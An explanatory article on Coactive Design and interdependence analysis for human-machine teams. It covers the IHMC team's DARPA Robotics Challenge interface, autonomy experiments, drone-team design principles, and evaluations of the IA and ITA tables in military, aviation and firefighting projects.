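The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a competition that the US defence research agency set up to encourage the development of robots for disaster work. Its first phase, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, took place entirely in simulation. Each team operated a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. There were three tasks:

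- walking through mud, over hills and through debris
- picking up a hose, attaching it to a spigot and turning a valve
- getting into a car, driving it along a road with obstacles and getting out

Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified out of 126 potential competitors. Over 56 hours, each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes for each attempt. DARPA kept the details of the versions secret and varied features such as the positions of objects and the stiffness of the valve. It also imposed a delay of at least 500 milliseconds on the link between operator and robot. Teams earned points for completing parts of the tasks, and their ranking also depended on speed and how little data they sent.

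The team from IHMC, where Coactive Design originated, won with 52 of a possible 60 points. These are the results of the top five teams. Higher figures are better, except for falls.

| Team | Points | Falls | Data saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 12 | 95 | 13,813 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 | 99 | 13,545 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 34 | 20 | 77 | 6,829 |
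| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 | 16,171 |
| NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and partners | 29 | 22 | 98 | 13,209 |

DARPA had limited the data link to push teams towards autonomous robots. IHMC accepted the penalty for sending more data and kept the operator closely involved. The teams had only nine months to prepare, so deciding what not to build also mattered. IHMC never wrote software to recognize the hose, because the operator could do that easily and Johnson and colleagues expected the operator to remain more reliable. Image recognition has improved so much since 2013 that a team might well decide differently now.

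The robot could not verify its own grasp when it picked up the hose, so the operator had to do it. The robot's hand blocked its camera's view of the hose, so the team used the robot's data to build a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any angle. In the five hose runs, the operator changed the angle an average of 34 times per run and gave 87 per cent of commands through this view instead of the robot's-eye view.

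The operator told the robot where the hose was by dragging a yellow virtual hose onto the real one in the picture. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one, so the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such corrections after first placing the virtual hose, and Johnson and colleagues believe that missing one could easily have ruined a run.

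The operator also had virtual arms. Before the robot moved, the virtual arm showed the position the real arm would take, and turned red if that position was impossible. The operator could then adjust the hand without working out the angles of the arm's six joints.

### What happened to the scripts

IHMC's engineers also tried to automate part of the hose task by recording the commands from a successful grasp and replaying them as a script. The script often failed. The robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose, and the operator had no chance to check because the script ran without a break.

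The engineers then let the operator play the script one step at a time, with a preview of the next movement. This made the robot's actions observable and predictable, but an operator who saw that the hand was about to miss could only abandon the script and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

The team used 50 scripts during the five hose runs, an average of 10 per run. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check on them and made seven corrections. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time by retrying, adjusting or using another method.

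Each script had an 84 per cent chance of success. If a run needs ten scripts and their failures are independent, the chance of completing it without a failure is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 per cent. A team that gave up after any failure, instead of recovering, would therefore have lost most of its hose runs.

The least used control was just as important. The operator used the virtual arms for 99 per cent of arm commands and set individual joints for the other 1 per cent. According to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five hose runs without control of individual joints. A designer who removed rarely used controls would have removed this one first. Usage figures don't measure a control's value, so the designer has to consider what would have happened without it in the runs where someone needed it.

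A similar thing happened in a driving run when the car went off the road on a sharp bend and the robot had to reverse to avoid a building. Its automatic routine for changing gear failed because the jolt had moved the robot in its seat. The operator could see what was wrong and put the car into reverse another way.

### How much the win proves

One team's victory can't show that Coactive Design caused it. The teams also differed in their engineers, operators and walking software, and nobody assigned the method at random. IHMC had worked especially hard on its walking software, but the second-placed team fell no more often than IHMC, so steadier walking doesn't obviously explain the 13-point gap. But falls are a crude measure, since a team that gets further through the mud has more chances to fall.

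The account also comes from the method's inventors, who were on the winning team. They accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same interface without Coactive Design. Other teams may have had similar features, and readers could not tell from the published scores.

The records of individual runs are better evidence than the ranking because they link particular features to particular recoveries. They support the narrower claim that, in a task full of surprises, an operator who could see, anticipate and correct the robot's actions rescued runs that would otherwise have failed. This claim still relies on the team's own judgement of what would have happened, since nobody repeated the runs with the features switched off.

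### More autonomy without more support

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already tested part of the reasoning in a controlled experiment, reported in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012). They studied what happens when designers make a machine more autonomous without helping it coordinate with people. They expected the human to have less work but also less idea of what the machine was doing, and they expected that beyond some point this loss of understanding would outweigh the reduction in work.

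The participants were 24 students at Delft, aged 19 to 39. Each played a game called Blocks World for Teams with a software agent as partner. The two had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a given order. Neither player could see the other, or any blocks outside the room they were in. Each student played at four levels of autonomy:

1. The student directed every action, such as entering a room or picking up a block.
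2. The agent combined some actions, so that one command sent it to a room and through the door.
3. The student named a colour to find or deliver, and the agent decided where to search.
4. The agent did the whole job and also decided which colour to go for next.

The agent made no mistakes in its own work. At all four levels, it told the student when it had finished a task and nothing else.

As expected, the students ranked the agent as less demanding at each higher level, and gave it fewer commands, but they also ranked themselves as less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both effects were statistically significant, with test values of 34.2 for workload and 49.7 for awareness against a threshold of 7.8.

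Coordination was worst at level 4. The agent blocked the student's way into a room far more often than at other levels. The two players also wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour, when the team needed only one of each. Players lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five at level 4 and three at level 1. Johnson and colleagues blame the losses at level 1 on overwork and those at level 4 on not knowing what the agent was doing. Both explanations are plausible, but ten blocks are too few to confirm them.

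When asked which team had performed best, 63 per cent of the students chose level 3 and only 17 per cent chose level 4. They also preferred to play with the level 3 agent again. Some said they could anticipate its actions, or that it was automatic but left them in control. Another reason given was that it was the "cleverest", although the level 4 agent could do more.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. Average times improved up to a point and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83 per cent of the students (20 of 24) were not fastest at level 4. That is only slightly more than the 75 per cent or so (18 students) expected if autonomy had no effect on speed, because there were four levels.

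Another result shows that idle time, a popular measure of efficiency, can be misleading. The agent was idle much less at higher levels, and least at level 4, but the team entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks as at lower levels.

In the experiment, no student played with a level 4 agent that announced which colour it was carrying. Such a message might have removed most of the duplicated work, or the students might have been too busy to read it. Level 4 also took away the commands available at lower levels, so the results can't separate the effects of seeing less and controlling less. The experiment shows that greater autonomy can harm coordination when a designer adds no support, but not how much any particular support would help.

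A later experiment, reported in *RT4T* by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, suggests where to begin. Twelve people played the block game in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. Typically, about 60 per cent of what they said was reports on progress and block locations, although a team could finish the game without them. When the order of the blocks was simple, players mostly discussed locations and who would do what. As the order became more complex, they talked mainly about progress. If the same is true of other work, a machine on a closely linked job should report what it has just picked up or started, as well as what it has finished, which is all the level 4 agent reported.

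### Design principles for teams that change

An interface like IHMC's for the hose task suits one operator and one robot with known roles. In larger teams, members drop out and swap jobs, so the designer can't specify in advance who has to tell whom what. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), also from IHMC, proposes a way for the software to determine this while the team is working.

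The first principle is to design all work as joint work, even if one team member may end up doing it alone. An engineer who writes a "grab the object" routine for one robot will tend to leave teammates no way to help. If the routine has separate steps for locating the object, planning the approach and closing the hand, a teammate can help with any of them.

The second principle is to keep the description of the work separate from the team and its strategy. This description, called a joint activity graph, is a tree of tasks and subtasks. It includes the information each task needs and produces, how information passes between tasks, and a rule for combining the results. Going to lunch, for example, consists of eating and paying, and succeeds only if both succeed. If either were enough, it would be a different activity. The graph doesn't specify who does each task or whether speed matters more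 than accuracy, so the same graph can serve different teams.

The third principle concerns who needs to know what. Information is relevant to a task if the task is under way and uses that information, directly or through the result of an earlier task. Suppose a drone is following a route that its software planned from a list of obstacles. A new obstacle is relevant to the drone because the route depends on the list, so a teammate who spots the obstacle can tell the drone without interrupting everyone else. This works only if the engineer made the list an input to the route planner. If the obstacles are fixed in the code, neither the drone nor its teammates can determine that the new obstacle is relevant.

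For the same reason, the software has to track who is taking part in each task. It also has to track whether two drones laying mines are doing one job together or separate jobs, because only drones on the same job need all of each other's results.

The researchers applied these principles to a version of capture the flag. Each team had drones, which could carry the enemy's flag home, and smart mines, which could send enemy drones back to their base but could not move by themselves. Drones could carry the mines into position or work together to outnumber an enemy drone. The players could see only a short distance, so they benefited from sharing information.

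The same graph worked in simulation for teams of 5 to 23 members, and with real machines for teams of 5 and 6. Drones went after the flag when they detected that no teammate was doing so. When two drones headed for the same mine, they detected the conflict and one switched to another. Drones also steered around enemies that only a distant teammate could see, although no engineer had written a routine for that case. The researchers report that these teams did at least as well as teams under central control and coped better with lost members and broken communication.

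Interruption caused the most instructive failure. A drone was carrying a mine when the enemy knocked out the teammate who was fetching the flag. The drone sensibly switched to the more urgent job of fetching the flag, but it kept trying and failing to pick it up because it was still holding the mine. The researchers concluded that designers have to plan for interruption from the start. For each task, they should decide what a team member must put down, finish or undo before leaving it, and what use the team can make of a half-finished result.

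All the players were machines, so the games don't show whether a person could follow or direct such a team. The researchers intended people to take part through an interface where they could accept a proposed action, reject it or suggest another. Two drones can exchange hundreds of messages while a person reads one, so a rule that selects relevant information for drones may still send a human teammate more than they can read.

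### Working alongside an AI agent

AI agents present the same design problem. In Anthropic's data on its programming agent, experienced users approved fewer actions in advance and interrupted more often. These users depend heavily on being able to see what the agent is doing, because no approval prompt will draw their attention to a mistake.

The three questions apply, for example, to an agent that reorganizes a company's customer records while an employee does other work. The employee must be able to see which records the agent has changed. A log kept by the surrounding software is better for this than the agent's own summary, which may omit an error the agent didn't notice. The employee must be able to count on the agent to pause at certain points, such as before it deletes anything. The employee must also be able to correct one step without starting again, as IHMC's operator could with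 the scripts. A stop button and a box for new instructions don't allow this if every correction makes the agent draw up a new plan.

Stopping the agent needs as much care as stopping the drone with the mine. An agent that halts partway through may leave half the records in the old format and half in the new, which could be worse than having them all in either format. The designer can have it complete the current batch, restore the previous version or list exactly what remains to be converted. An emergency stop should still work immediately, and the records can be repaired later.

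A designer can find out how well people would manage with such an agent by running a trial similar to the robot contest and the block game, since neither of those can show it. An evaluator stops the agent at random moments, asks the employee what it has done and what it was about to do, and compares the answers with the log. The employee then corrects the agent, and the evaluator checks whether its next actions change accordingly. Repeating the trial after a month of routine use would show whether the employee still watches closely enough to step in.

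## Where the analysis has been used and how well it worked

ITA is the newest form of the method and has the shortest record. Most practical experience comes from the older IA table, or from Coactive Design more broadly, and even that evidence varies greatly in strength. Some engineers have used the analysis to decide what to build, while other people have only tried it in a design exercise. For several settings, researchers have only suggested using it.

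| Application | Version of the method | How far it went | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC's robots in the DARPA contests | IA table and OPD | Engineers built a system with it | The operator's displays and controls |
| UTACC, a US Marine Corps project | IA table | A team prepared a demonstration with it | Which requirements the team took up first |
| SafeTeam, a European aviation project | OPD and other parts of Coactive Design, without the IA table | Designers tried it on two digital assistants | Which existing tasks they checked for side effects |
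| Rob, a firefighting robot | ITA table | Five people tried it for 20 minutes | No reported change |
| Disaster response, search and rescue, cooking, driving, healthcare | ITA table | Researchers suggested it | Nothing |

Centeio Jorge and colleagues say the five settings in the last row could benefit from ITA, but this is not evidence that anyone has used it there. The studies they cite for these settings, such as one on surgeons' teamwork in robot-assisted operations, came out between 2018 and 2023, before they published the table.

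A web search for ITA by name found no independent use in 2025 or 2026, but it may have missed papers that mention the method only in passing, and a company or fire service could use it without publishing. Centeio Jorge's own later experiment with the robots Argo and Bolt tested plans that followed people's willingness, but did not test whether the table leads to better plans.

### A reconnaissance team for the US Marines

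In 2013 the US Marine Corps began exploring Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC), a project to team a small group of Marines with drones and ground robots that scout for them. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School had already written out the steps of a reconnaissance mission, but had not recorded how much the Marines and machines would have to interact at each step. Zach's *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* (2016) puts those steps into IA tables and adds that information. For every subtask, the tables compare three ways of sharing the work among one Marine, one drone and one ground robot.

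The analysis produced a long list of requirements, mostly for the screen through which Marines and machines would communicate. Zach noticed that the information they had to exchange fell into five groups. Marines had to specify which area mattered and which parts of it to scan first, and the machines had to report what the vehicles could do, what their sensors could do and how long the work would take.

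In one example, Zach derives a requirement from such a relationship. A Marine might move the edge of the search area a few millimetres on a tablet without realizing that this adds three hours of scanning and a refuelling stop. Zach therefore asked for a map that shows the scanning time as the Marine adjusts the boundary. If the time available shrinks later, the machines should scan the high-priority areas first.

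The team was short of time and money before a 2016 demonstration, so it also used the tables to decide where to concentrate, and took up only a few of the requirements. Zach advised the engineers not to work on highly autonomous threat recognition, because a Marine who gets a simple cue can quickly confirm or dismiss a possible threat. IHMC had reasoned the same way when it left its operator to recognize the hose.

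UTACC is therefore good evidence that an IA table can direct the effort of a real project, but not that the resulting team scouted any better. Zach recommended the method for all of the Marine Corps' future human-machine projects while other students were still working out how to measure the team's performance. He had learned the method from Matthew Johnson, its lead developer, during two visits to IHMC, and a team without that help might find it harder to use.

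The tables left open an important decision about permissions. They include one Marine, but the intended unit has four. Zach asked whether all four should be able to direct the machines, or whether the leader should have a tablet with full permissions and the others a view-only display. An IA table has no column for recording that choice, whereas an ITA table does, although its designers built it for pairs.

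### Digital assistants in aviation

SafeTeam, an EU-funded project, worked on two digital assistants. One predicts whether an aircraft's landing approach will become unstable, so that the pilots can react. The other, Victor5, shows air traffic controllers which aircraft may come too close to each other.

The SafeTeam project's researchers wanted a procedure for designers with little or no training in human factors, the study of how people work with technology. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) describes the procedure, which aims for "80% of the results for 20% of the cost". It borrows observability, predictability and directability from Coactive Design, along with that method's repeated cycle of analysis, design and evaluation. It also draws on the levels of automation of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

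SafeTeam uses a task tree and a list instead of the IA table. Designers colour each task in the tree by who does it, then redraw the tree with the new assistant included. They then list the new tasks, the existing tasks that these affect, the risks and possible remedies. The list has no columns for willingness or permission, so SafeTeam's experience can't show whether ITA's additions are useful.

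An example list for the landing assistant has two new tasks, collecting data on the approach and predicting whether it will become unstable, and five existing tasks that they affect. Three of the existing tasks are monitoring speed, track and vertical track, and the other two are announcements that one pilot makes to the other. Identifying these affected tasks is the main practical benefit of the exercise, because an engineer who thought only about the prediction might never ask whether pilots will watch the speed less closely once software is predicting unstable approaches for them.

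SafeTeam gives more detail about how the two assistants changed the procedure than about how the procedure changed the assistants. The researchers found that designers needed more help than the early guidance gave, so they added instructions for drawing the tree, topics to discuss while sharing out tasks, seven design principles and a list of questions about risk.

SafeTeam's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023) describes applying one of these early versions to Victor5. Two controllers normally share a sector of airspace. The executive controller talks to the aircraft and keeps them apart, while the planner coordinates with neighbouring sectors and looks for conflicts further ahead. The developers intended Victor5 for the planner, who could pass on its information before the matter became urgent, and a controller would have to approve any solution it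 proposed. That is a sensible limit on a new machine, but these uses did not come from the analysis, because the developers had planned them while building Victor5.

SafeTeam also lists several drawbacks of Coactive Design. The method needs a formal task analysis first, which can be too expensive for some organizations. It also offers no direct way to return to the analysis when engineers find during development that the technology can't do what the design requires. The second problem is easy to fix, because the design team can decide to revisit the table at that point.

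A more serious objection comes from what researchers call the law of stretched systems. When new technology frees some of a person's time, the organization tends to fill it with other work. An officer who supports one search robot well may, a year later, have two robots and the radio log to look after, and the support that the plan relied on will then come late or not at all. The table can't prevent this, but a designer can write down how much of the officer's attention each supporting role needs, so that anyone who wants to add a duty can see what it would displace.

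### Two rounds of evaluation for ITA

Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated their table twice. In the first round, they separately interviewed two pairs of human-machine interaction researchers, aged 25 to 35. Each pair spent an hour and a half filling in the early 24-cell version of the table for a cooking task and answering questions about it.

Most of them wanted to use the table in their own research, for example to design experiments or explanations. They found so many cells overwhelming, disliked the colour code, and thought some dimensions might overlap. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treated this round as a pilot. They summarized the main comments without a formal analysis and used them to shorten the table.

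The second round was an online focus group, also an hour and a half long, with two firefighters and three researchers. The firefighters' department already had a robot that could drive, film and put out fires, with a firefighter steering it from a tablet. The group imagined that the robot could drive itself and was searching a burning building that people could not enter. They had 20 minutes to fill in the table for four subtasks: planning a route, moving, scanning a space and interpreting the scan. Afterwards they said what they liked best and least, and when they would and would not use the table.

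Two people then labelled the comments by topic, one of them the paper's first author and the other someone from outside the field. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone would produce 20 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.65 means they agreed on 72 per cent of cases. That kappa counts as substantial agreement under one common guide and moderate under another. Kappa measures how consistently the two people sorted the comments, not how good the table is.

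| When it came up | Topic | Comments | Participants (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the exercise | What the roles mean | 23 | 4 |
| | What the subtasks cover | 11 | 4 |
| | What the dimensions mean | 10 | 4 |
| | How to choose and evaluate options | 4 | 3 |
| | Wanting answers besides yes and no | 2 | 2 |
| Liked best | Good structure | 4 | 3 |
| Liked least | Unclear definitions | 4 | 3 |
| | Answers depend on the context | 3 | 3 |
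| | No criteria for choosing | 2 | 2 |
| Would use it for | Planning | 5 | 4 |
| | Designing the robot | 4 | 4 |
| | Starting a discussion | 3 | 1 |
| Would not use it | With people of a different mindset | 3 | 2 |
| | In rapidly changing situations | 1 | 1 |

Some comments had more than one label. The first three rows add up to 44 labels on only 34 comments, because confusion about a subtask often led to confusion about the roles in it.

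The participants completed the table, and one was pleased that they had all agreed on the result after so much discussion. Two participants particularly valued the column for external factors. One of them liked being able to explain that a machine is able and willing, "but we just cannot let that AI do that right now". This supports the decision to separate permission from ability, at least for explaining a plan to other people.

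Four of the five said they would use the table for planning, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they were asked under what circumstances they would use it, which invites people to think of some. Similarly, Centeio Jorge and colleagues count more positive comments than negative ones in the answers, but they had asked for both kinds. They conclude that the table improves communication, but they didn't measure communication or have a second group do the same exercise without the table. The participants might have had an equally useful discussion over a plain list of tasks.

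Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and that its members influenced one another's answers. They also report no change to Rob or to the department's plans. The exercise is best read as a usability test, and it was valuable as one because it exposed a problem in the method that its designers still have to solve.

### Who is driving a remotely steered robot?

The participants disagreed on how to classify teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. One thought a firefighter steering Rob from a tablet was joint work. Another said, "Teleoperating sounds like human support and not joint." It could also count as human work, because the firefighter makes all the decisions.

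The choice of label changes the result. Suppose Rob is also able and allowed to drive itself, and a human can take part only by steering it with a tablet. These are the answers for "move through the building" under each reading.

| Teleoperation counts as | Human alone | Machine alone | Both jointly | Feasible configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | Yes | Yes | No | Human alone; machine alone |
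| Joint work | No | Yes | Yes | Machine alone; machine with human support; both jointly |
| Human support | No | Yes | No | Machine alone |

In the last row, the firefighter's steering is missing from the plan because the short table has no row for support, which is inferred from joint work. To restore the steering, the designer has to mark joint work as feasible, which gives the same answers as the second reading. The first reading lists the human as working alone, so a designer might overlook the radio link and the video picture that the steering depends on.

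Centeio Jorge and colleagues recommend the split described earlier, with separate rows for deciding the next movement and making it, so that no one has to define teleoperation.

The focus group's list had separate rows for planning a route and moving, but participants still confused the two. At one point, a participant realized that the group had been discussing route planning, not movement. Steering fits neither row well, since a firefighter can steer the robot around a fallen chair without changing the route, and the robot's motors do the moving. Separate rows for choosing the route, steering and turning the wheels would fit better.

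But each extra row adds nine answers, so splitting rows isn't practical for every disagreement. Writing a one-sentence definition beside the row before anyone answers, such as "the performer is whoever decides the next movement", often takes less work. The dimensions need definitions too. One participant didn't know whether to consider external factors when answering about willingness. A designer can settle this by asking whether the person would do the task if nothing outside them prevented it.

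### Detail against effort

The focus group wanted the table to contain more information but take less work. Two participants wanted an answer between yes and no, and three disliked having to revise the answers whenever the context changed. Centeio Jorge and colleagues relate this to a 1989 model by Fred Davis, in which people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. More detail makes the table more useful but harder to fill in.

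The group had 20 minutes to fill in nine cells for each of four subtasks, or about 33 seconds per answer. At that pace, revising one row would take roughly five minutes. An experienced designer would be faster than these beginners, who had to discuss every answer, but a burning building can change completely in five minutes. One participant understandably would not use the table in rapidly changing situations.

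A fire service can avoid most of this problem by doing the analysis beforehand. It could fill in one table for a building with a sound floor and another for a building that may collapse, then turn each into a short instruction for the officer in charge. During the fire, the officer only has to recognize which instruction applies. But this requires people who will work through the tables in quiet periods, and two participants doubted that all of their colleagues would.

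Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest replacing the cell-by-cell work with a guided conversation, in which the user answers questions and software fills in the table. They have not tested this. Such software could skip questions that no longer matter, such as whether a firefighter is willing to enter a building the rules forbid them to enter.

### How to test the method

The most direct test would compare plans that designers make with and without the table. Evaluators could give many small design teams the same brief for a search robot, background information and amount of time. One group of teams would get only a list of tasks, a second would get the IA table and a third the ITA table. The first group needs the list because breaking a job into tasks is helpful in itself, and without it evaluators would wrongly credit the tables with that benefit. Comparing the second and third groups would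 show what the questions about willingness and permission add.

SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025) gives the usual rules for such experiments. The conditions should differ only in what is being tested, there should be enough repetitions, and the order of conditions should vary. For this test, though, it is better to give each design team only one method, because people who have used the ITA table will keep asking about permission even without it.

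The evaluators can hide ten problems in the brief, such as a rule against opening doors, a stairwell where the radio fails, or an officer who would have to watch two robots at once. They then count how many each plan deals with. They should also count the good arrangements that a team rejected by mistake, since a method that led designers to reject everything would catch every problem. The judges should not know which method produced which plan.

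The number of design teams needed in each group is roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference the evaluators want to be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual five per cent significance level. If teams with only a list catch 5 problems on average, teams with the table catch 6.5 and the standard deviation is 2, each group needs 16 × 4 / 2.25, or about 28 teams. That is a large study, but a brief on paper makes it affordable.

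The same study can measure whether different designers fill in the table the same way. Kappa would work here too, applied to the designers' answers instead of the labels on their comments. Low agreement on the rows about steering would confirm that the roles need better definitions. The evaluators could then test whether a written definition or a further split improves agreement more.

Plans that look better on paper may still make no difference in a fire, so researchers should next try some of them in practice. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, cite a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, most of them in laboratories. They call for standard test environments, which would let different research groups compare results. Researchers could test ITA first in a simulated building, then in a training exercise with real firefighters.

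SafeTeam lists measures for ten aspects of human-machine teamwork, including team performance, trust, workload and coordination. For a search team, the most important results are how many victims it misses and how long the search takes. Evaluators should also record every time a machine breaks a rule, and whether people's trust matches the machine's success rate. Halfway through, they could cut the radio link or withdraw a permission, and time how long each team takes to find another way to work. This would test the claim that keeping a separate record of permissions makes plans easier to change.

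Except for the permissions, every answer in the table is also a prediction that an exercise can check. Trying only the arrangements that the table allows would never reveal a wrong "no", but evaluators can safely try some of the rejected ones in a simulation.

If a design team spends two days on the analysis table, a fair comparison gives the other teams two more days to rehearse with the robot, which might reveal the same problems. People who had no part in developing the method should run the study and return after six months of regular use. By then the operators may have taken on the extra duties that SafeTeam warns about, and the evaluators can see whether the robot still gets the planned support when it needs it.
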